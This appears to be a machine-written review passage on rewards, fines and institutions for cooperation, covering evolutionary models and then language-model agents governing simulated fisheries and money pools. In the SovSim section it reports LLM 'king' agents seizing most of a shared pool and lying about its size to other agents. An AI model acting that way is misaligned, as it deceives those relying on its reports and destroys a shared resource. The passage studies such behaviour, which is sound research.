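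Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, found the same conflict in a smaller model. They tested peer punishment and peer reward separately in a population of 50 playing the running game, with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward led to higher welfare in most cases. Welfare usually fell as punishment became more effective relative to its cost.

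They then studied an institution that could reward cooperators or fine defectors. Rewards and fines delivered with equal efficiency produced the same level of cooperation but affected welfare differently. When only 70% of what the institution spent on rewards reached recipients, welfare was highest at a reward of about 1.2, with roughly half the population cooperating.

One can check this by calculating the net gain from each cooperator. In the running game, each cooperator raises the total payoff by 1. A reward of 1.2 costs the institution 1.71, so 0.51 is lost in the transfer and the net gain is 0.49 per cooperator. If half of the population cooperates, this averages about 0.24 per agent. If the institution raises the reward to 2 and everybody cooperates, it loses 0.86 on each reward, and the net gain falls by about 40%, to 0.14 per agent, even though cooperation has doubled.

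Fines produced positive welfare only when the institution was efficient. When it could impose a fine of 3 for each unit it spent, welfare was highest at a fine of about 1.6, with roughly 80% cooperating. At that level, fining each remaining defector reduced the population's total payoff by 2.13, with 1.6 lost by the defector and 0.53 spent by the institution. This result therefore depends on some agents continuing to defect.

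Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, looked for a general rule. They prove that the incentive with the highest welfare is either zero or close to the amount that just cancels the gain from defecting, and gets closer to it as agents become more likely to copy better earners. In one of their examples, which has the incentives of the running game, there are 100 agents and 80% of the spending on rewards reaches the recipients. The best reward is then either zero or close to 1.02, which costs the institution about 1.28. (The gap is 1.02 rather than 1 because agents don't play against themselves.)

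The rule is less informative about a lasting institution than it seems, because of how Nguyen and colleagues count welfare. They add up payoffs only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors, so the sum leaves out any period of full cooperation that a stronger incentive might bring. When the incentive exactly cancels the gain from defecting, neither strategy has an advantage, so the mixed period lasts longer and more payoffs enter the sum. In their formula for very strong copying and 100 agents, the longer mixed period alone makes the sum about 1.7 times as large as it is at a slightly higher incentive.

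The same issue affects their comparison of rewards and fines. They show that equally efficient rewards give higher welfare than fines for any budget if the efficiency is above a certain threshold. With 100 agents, the threshold is met if 9% of the spending on rewards reaches the recipients. They found that the best fine was usually zero unless cooperating was extremely productive, as in their example where its benefit was 25 times its cost. But their sum leaves out the period after everyone has started to cooperate, when fines have their main advantage over rewards. Han and colleagues' model continues after one strategy has taken over, so it is better evidence that cooperation and welfare can conflict.

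### The cheapest incentive that works

Much of the earlier theory gave the institution a different goal, which was to reach a target level of cooperation as cheaply as possible. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, give the smallest incentive that keeps a population of N agents cooperating for at least a share ω of the time. In the running game it is

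θ = 1 + 2/(N − 1) + log(ω/(1 − ω)) / (β(N − 1)),

where β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. The first two terms cancel the gain from defecting, and the last one overcomes chance.

*Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2024) studies a policy of paying only while cooperators are scarce, which an institution might adopt to save money. The table applies the paper's formulas to the running game with 100 agents and β = 0.1.

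| Target share of time spent cooperating | Smallest incentive if the institution always pays | Smallest incentive if it pays only while at most 50 agents cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| 90% | 1.24 | 2.46 |
| 99% | 1.48 | 2.94 |

If the institution stops paying once there are 50 cooperators, it needs roughly twice the incentive, because defectors then regain their full advantage, as they did when Baumann and colleagues switched off their planner. If it paid only when there was a single cooperator, it would need an incentive of about 123 to reach 90%.

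A larger incentive can cost less in total than the smallest sufficient one. When payoffs strongly influence copying, total spending in the prisoner's dilemma rises, falls and rises again as the incentive grows. The 2025 study suggests that spending falls because many agents switch to cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, spending peaked and then dropped sharply, since the institution is less necessary once most agents cooperate. The study also tested a hybrid policy that uses either rewards or fines, whichever costs less at the time. Like Baumann and colleagues' planner, it switches from rewards to fines as cooperation spreads.

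Someone still has to set the target for a cost-minimising institution. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a high target can force the institution to spend more than is best for welfare. If rewards create value, the institution may instead stop at an incentive that is too small. In their model, when rewards are worth more than they cost, increasing them eventually raises welfare without limit because handing out money itself creates wealth. This result follows from the assumed efficiency of rewards and is no reason to expect a real institution to have an unlimited budget.

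### What these models give the institution

The two studies of cost-minimising institutions assume that the institution always knows how many agents are cooperating and never mistakes a defector for a cooperator. The joint model also requires the institution to distinguish punishers from plain cooperators. When nobody defects, punishers and plain cooperators behave identically, and the same problem prevented peer punishers from fining second-order free-riders. An institution that subsidised punishers would have to rely on their own declarations, and any cooperator could make the same declaration to collect the money. Requiring punishers to pay into a fund in advance would make the difference visible again, but it would also bring back the fund's running cost.

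The joint model also exempts the outside institution from competition. The institution "always acts and cannot be outcompeted", whereas punishers and rewarders disappear if they earn too little, so the comparison between peer and institutional incentives is uneven. In the models by Sigmund and colleagues and by Ishikawa and Fontanari, agents can abandon the fund, and the fund can collapse.

The agents also do not pay for the outside institution. Its spending is subtracted from measured welfare but not from any agent's payoff, so no strategy can gain by avoiding the cost. In the running game, a reward of 1.5 for every cooperator would cost 1.5 per agent once everyone cooperated. A levy of 1.5 on each agent, whatever it does, would cover this without weakening the incentive to cooperate. But an agent would gain more by collecting the reward without paying the levy, so the institution would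 also need the power to enforce payment.

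## Rules, leaders and sanctions among language-model agents

Unlike agents that only copy one another's strategies, language models can argue, write rules and vote on them, so researchers can let a group choose its own institution. Most of these agents have fixed parameters, so they don't learn in the sense used in earlier sections. Their behaviour changes with the text they read, which can include a record of past rounds, the other agents' arguments and any rule the group has adopted.

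An independent learner in the running game needs many rounds to respond to a new incentive, whereas a language model can respond as soon as it reads about a fine or a contract, though it may also ignore what it reads. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, play a public goods game for ten rounds. People who play this game contribute about 0.9 tokens less each round, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size, so giving an agent a memory of past rounds doesn't guarantee that it will adapt to them. The largest model contributed more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end. But when the prompt announced the final round, it almost always contributed as before, although nobody could respond to its choice afterwards.

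### A fishery that can collapse

Much of this work builds on GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. In its best-known version, language models fish from a shared lake. Each round, every agent decides how much to catch, and then the agents talk and reflect. The remaining fish multiply up to the lake's capacity, and the simulation ends if too few are left.

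Borah (2026) reports in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* that only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of their catches. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* that cooperation improved when the prompt spelled out what would happen if everyone caught too much.

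Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 fish, and the fish left after each harvest double, up to that limit. The group can catch 50 a round indefinitely. An agent that takes one extra fish gains 1 now, but the lake has 2 fewer fish in the next round. If the group then catches 2 fewer to let the stock recover, and shares the loss equally, the agent loses 0.4, for a net gain of 0.6, while the other four lose 1.6 between them. With 20 agents, the one that took the extra fish later loses only 0.1 fish. If everyone knows which round is the last, they know that taking an extra fish in that round won't reduce any later catch.

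### Electing a leader

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added leaders to GovSim. Their framework, AgentElect, runs for up to six cycles:

1. Four candidates each write an agenda for managing the lake.
2. The other agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes becomes leader for the cycle.
3. All the agents, including the losing candidates, privately choose how much to catch. The agenda is only advice.
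4. The leader, which alone sees what each agent caught, reports to the group. In some runs the prompt lets agents lie.
5. The group discusses the results, and each agent notes lessons for the next cycle.

The researchers gave each candidate one of four personas. An altruistic candidate puts the group's catch above its own, a prosocial one tries to raise the group's catch, an individualistic one focuses on its own catch, and a competitive one aims to do better than everyone else. The voters had no such persona.

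Across three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups without a leader. Elected leaders raised the total catch by 16.7% and survival time by 35.5% compared with leaders that the researchers appointed for the whole run, averaged over the four personas. Most of the gain seems to come from having a leader at all, since these figures imply that an average appointed leader raised the catch by about 33% and survival time by about 69% compared with no leader.

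The table shows results from runs in which the prompt asked agents to be honest.

| Leadership | Total catch, 8 agents (GPT-4o) | Cycles survived | Total catch, 20 agents (GPT-4.1) | Cycles survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Appointed, average of four personas | 167 | 3.8 | 131 | 3.4 |
| Elected, average of three sets of candidates | 179 | 4.5 | 161 | 5.6 |
| Appointed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 105 | 1.5 |
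| Appointed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 173 | 6.0 |

In both settings, an appointed prosocial leader did better than elected leaders did on average. Elections seem to help mainly by keeping bad leaders out. Prosocial and altruistic candidates dominated the voting, while competitive ones often got no votes. A designer who can reliably build a prosocial leader might do better to appoint one, and an election is more useful when nobody knows in advance which candidates are prosocial.

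Even the smaller gain of 16.7% may not be due to voting. An eight-agent group with elections contains four agents with personas, and all four of them fish, while a group with an appointed leader contains only one. If the lake doubles each cycle, eight agents can sustainably take 6.25 each. The altruistic candidates took between 3 and 5, which left extra fish in the lake whoever won. A cleaner test would keep the same four candidates but choose the leader by lot, and none of the three settings did this.

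The losing candidates also made the catches less equal. When one candidate of each persona ran, the competitive one took about 11 units a cycle, nearly twice the sustainable share. Losing the election didn't restrain it because nothing enforced the winner's agenda. On a scale where 1 is perfect equality, groups with elected leaders scored 0.79 and groups with an appointed prosocial leader scored 0.97.

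Leadership mattered more in the larger groups. All the groups of 20 without a leader collapsed in the first cycle, as one might expect when each agent bears so little of the damage it does. Appointing an average leader brought a gain of 31 units, and electing one instead brought a further 30. The groups that survived were cautious. Those with elected leaders caught about 29 units per cycle, well below the 50 that a full lake can sustain if the fish double.

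### Leaders that can take what they want

The leaders in AgentElect could only advise and could lose the next election. Borah's simulation, SovSim, gives one agent real power over the resource and gives the others no way to remove it. Four agents draw on a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and the money left in the pool doubles each round, up to $120. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. Taking one more dollar therefore immediately earns an agent 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 of a dollar and costs each of the others 1/4 of a dollar.

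That is a weak temptation compared with the fishery, and five of the six models in the main comparison always lasted all 12 rounds when the four agents had equal power. The table shows the results when one agent had more power, averaged over 11 models with five runs each. The survival rate is the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds.

| Dominant agent | Its extra power | Fall in survival rate compared with equal power |
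|---|---|---|
| Boss | Moves last, after seeing what the others took | 34.5% |
| King | Moves last and can take everything that remains | 72.7% |
| King that can misreport | Also tells the others how much is in the pool, truthfully or not | 87.3% |

A selfish king would earn more by keeping the pool going, so greed alone doesn't explain these collapses. If all four agents take $15 a round, the pool recovers fully and each earns 20 a round, or 240 over the game. If the king instead takes the $75 left by the others, it earns 25 and the game ends. GPT-4o and o3 came closer to acting like a selfish king who plans ahead. In the runs where their pool survived, the king took little until the final round, then a large share.

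The other models' failures don't seem to come from ignorance of the rules either. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered all 50 test questions about how much an agent could sustainably take, but as king it took 96% of the remaining pool and ended every game after one round. In another test, o4-mini spotted every false statement about the size of the pool. Its groups still lasted only 1.2 rounds on average with a king that could misreport, because agents that can't object or punish gain little from detecting a lie.

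The two leadership studies are compatible. Faulkner and colleagues' leaders coordinated agents that kept control of their own catches, while Borah's kings could undo everyone else's restraint. Neither study tested whether the prospect of an election would restrain an agent with a king's powers.

### A norm put to the vote

A group can also vote on a rule without choosing a leader. Gupta and colleagues built a fishery in which agents have to learn from experience how their actions affect their payoffs. In each round, an agent chooses how hard to fish, sees how some of its peers fared and may give up some of its own payoff to punish one of them. Each agent then proposes a norm in a sentence or two, and the group votes. All the agents receive the winning text and judge for themselves whether anybody has broken it.

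This takes two calls to the model per agent per round, which in a large group is fewer than a discussion with many turns per agent would need. To find out how much the vote helped, the researchers removed the vote, the information about peers, or both. They did this with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, in lakes with fast and slow regrowth, and with agents that started from selfish norms, altruistic norms or a mixture. A run lasted at most 50 rounds and ended early if the stock collapsed or an agent starved.

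| What the agents had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Information about peers' results | 17.6 |
| A norm chosen by vote | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23 |

The last figure is calculated from the overall average of 21.0, assuming each version had the same number of runs. Adding information about peers to a voted norm thus shortened survival on average. In a fishery, the agent that has just caught the most looks the most successful until the stock runs out, so learning from successful peers can spread overfishing. Gupta and colleagues give a similar explanation.

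How well the vote worked depended on the model. With only a voted norm, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds on average, compared with 32.3 for the other two models. In the full version with fast regrowth, DeepSeek-R1 groups kept revising the effort level their norm prescribed and often reached the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o groups hardly changed theirs and usually lasted about 30 rounds. Some groups that started with altruistic norms caught too little and starved.

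### Laws that agents write

Nothing forces an agent to follow a voted norm or a leader's agenda. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents pass laws that a program then enforces. In this version of GovSim, called GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents fish for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 units a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. Laws pass as follows:

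1. After the harvest, the agents discuss possible rules, and each may propose a law written as a short Python program.
2. A checker runs the proposal on a copy of the game. It returns laws that break its own rules, for example by creating money, and the author has up to two attempts to repair them.
3. The agents see a summary of the law and its immediate effects, then vote.
4. A law that wins a majority takes effect and runs again in every later round.

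Laws can cap catches, fine agents, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group. The agents decide the content of the laws within limits set by Rehm, who chose what a law can change and what appears on the ballot. Enforcement is perfect and free, as it is for the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested.

Rehm tested eight models in three lakes, with five runs per model. The main measure is the share of runs in which the group lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves. Rehm calls this intact survival, although it also includes runs in which the group deliberately removed members.

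| | Plenty of fish | Just enough | Too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable catch per round (the group needs 35) | 50 | Falls to 32.5 | Falls to 28 |
| No laws | 52.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Laws by majority vote | 75.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Laws by a single agent, without a vote | – | – | 15.0% |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | – | – | 27.5% |
| Majority vote, with 100 units in the treasury | – | – | 27.5% |

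With plenty of fish, 30 of 40 runs stayed intact when groups voted on laws, compared with 21 of 40 when groups could talk but had no laws (p = .035). Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for them raises the p-value to .211, so the benefit of laws is promising but not established.

Letting a majority make laws hardly helped when there were too few fish to feed all five agents. A sustainable catch of 28 feeds four agents, so the group could have saved itself by removing one member early. Instead, in the only intact run under ordinary majority voting, it passed a law that removed four of the five. One of those four had written the law, and three of them had voted for it.

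Rehm argues that the groups had ideas but failed to vote them through. Across all three lakes, laws that would immediately remove a named agent made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of these laws passed, compared with 35.4% of catch limits. Even the agents that such a law would have spared rarely supported it. However, 91 of the 118 such laws proposed in the poorest lake would have removed two or more agents at once. Since a well-managed lake could feed four agents, voters had a good reason to reject many of them.

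A single lawmaker could act without a vote, so every proposed removal took effect. Intact survival occurred in 6 of 40 runs, compared with 1 of 40 under majority voting, a difference that may be due to chance (p = .062). Single lawmakers also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than majorities (3.27 compared with 3.73), so the test doesn't isolate the effect of having no vote.

Extended reasoning and a stocked treasury had the same success rate but worked differently. With extended reasoning, groups passed 10.62 laws per run, and in all 11 intact runs they relied on removing members. With the treasury, all five agents remained in 10 of the 11 intact runs. If the lake is well managed, the group falls short by at most 7 units a round, or 84 over 12 rounds, so a treasury of 100 could feed everyone. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the treasury, and most groups collapsed before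 the end.

### What is on the ballot

The wording of a ballot could change the result more than the law's content did. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and changed when it would remove an agent. When the removal was immediate and the ballot named the agent, 8.3% of voters approved. When the removal would happen in a later round, so that the ballot listed no immediate effects, 54.7% approved. Approval of the deferred law was 32.6% when the ballot said which agent it would eventually remove. Two-thirds of the voters who saw a short summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had not overlooked it.

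Adding a sentence to the prompt could have an even larger effect. In a separate test with too few fish, 34% of agents voted for their own removal when nothing was added. The share rose to 91% with a sentence about duty to the community and fell to 2.5% with one about acting in their own interest. This makes it hard to say how willing a model is to sacrifice itself. It also means that whoever writes the ballot and the prompts has a good deal of control over a group that is meant to govern itself.

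### Rules from outside or inside

An outside designer can write rules and test them in simulation before imposing them on the agents. *Internal vs. External*, whose deliberating agents never proposed peer punishment, compared such rules with those that agents adopted themselves. The researchers found the outside rules through an automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a set of rules and the search favoured versions that scored well in simulated games. In the other condition, each agent could propose up to two changes every ten rounds, and the group voted on them immediately, without debate.

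The main test was a public goods game with six agents, 40 rounds and 10 tokens per agent per round. The pot was multiplied by r = 1.5 during the search. An agent could spend one token to take three tokens from another, and an overseer removed the poorest agent every ten rounds. Under the outside rules, agents had to contribute all 10 tokens, announce that they would, and spend one token punishing anyone who contributed less.

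The researchers scored each run by

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C.

V is the share of agents still in the game at the end. The overseer removes four of the six agents, so V is always 1/3 and adds 0.1 to every score. The main text and the appendix define the other two terms differently, but the results fit the appendix better. In the appendix, P is average wealth divided by what an agent would earn over 40 rounds if everyone always contributed in full, with a maximum of 1, and C is the share of tokens spent on punishment. The highest possible score is 0.6.

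| Multiplier r | No rules | Rules the agents adopted | Rules from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The outside rules performed best by a clear margin with r = 1.5 but came last with r = 0.75, where the group loses a quarter of a token for every token contributed.

The outside rules' score hardly changes with r because of how P is calculated. The overseer removes agents at regular intervals, so an agent plays 30 of the 40 rounds on average. If everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, P is therefore 0.75 and S is 0.475, whatever r is. The scores in the last column are almost exactly 0.475, so the agents must have kept contributing even when it made them all poorer. At r = 0.75, they could have reached 0.6 by keeping their tokens.

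The same calculation casts doubt on the researchers' view that punishment explains much of the outside rules' success. Agents under those rules must have punished very rarely, because more punishment would have lowered their score. The threat of punishment may have helped, but the agents may simply have obeyed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens.

At a multiplier of r = 1, the agents' own rules seem to have helped mainly by reducing punishment rather than by leading agents to choose their contributions better. Contributions neither create nor destroy wealth at this multiplier, so under the appendix's definitions only punishment can lower the score below 0.475. Groups without rules scored 0.422, while groups with their own rules scored 0.465.

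The reversal at r = 0.75 is evidence against outside rules that nobody updates, but not against outside rules in general. The deliberating agents knew the current multiplier when they voted, and an outside body that noticed the multiplier had changed could run the search again. The researchers suggest starting with outside rules and letting agents amend them.

The outside rules also worked best in a grid world where teams gathered materials for building projects, but neither kind of rule helped in a trading game. All the agents ran on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, in groups of six. The ranking could change with models that follow written instructions less closely or draft rules better.

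### Punishment among language models

Language models have also done poorly when given the option of peer punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) studied this in SanctSim, a public goods game with sanctioning institutions. According to Borah's summary, models trained to reason opted out of costly punishment and free-rode more than other models, which lowered both their own payoffs and the group's.

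This seems to conflict with Rehm's finding that extended reasoning helped groups survive. One possible explanation is that a model that reasons carefully about its own payoff has an incentive to second-order free-ride, whereas proposing a law does not reduce the proposer's payoff.

Teo compared language models directly with people. Four players each received 20 tokens a round, and each contributed token returned 0.4 to every player. In one version, players could also pay 1 token to take 3 from another. The table shows average contributions in the tenth and final round.

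| Players | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens and slightly lowered those of models of every size. This is partly because, without punishment, people's contributions fell almost to zero while the models' did not, so the models' had less room to rise. But every model contributed well under 20 tokens, so an increase was still possible.

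Punishment failed partly because agents often punished the wrong targets, a problem that also undermines punishment among reinforcement learners. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more than low ones. Agents that had just been punished were hardly more likely to punish in the next round, so revenge doesn't explain this pattern. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

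The largest model punished mostly low contributors, but its contributions still didn't rise. Teo attributes this to the models settling on a level of contribution that suits the type of game and not revising it during play. If so, even well-aimed punishment would have little effect on them. The evidence comes from one family of fairly small models, in a working draft by an independent researcher. The pattern of who punished whom also varied with the wording, and the software counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish.

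Gupta and colleagues' fishery simulation gives only indirect evidence on the same question. Cooperation soon collapsed when they switched off punishment partway through a run, but the agents in that test followed fixed formulas. In their experiments with language models, they removed the vote and the information about peers but left punishment in place.
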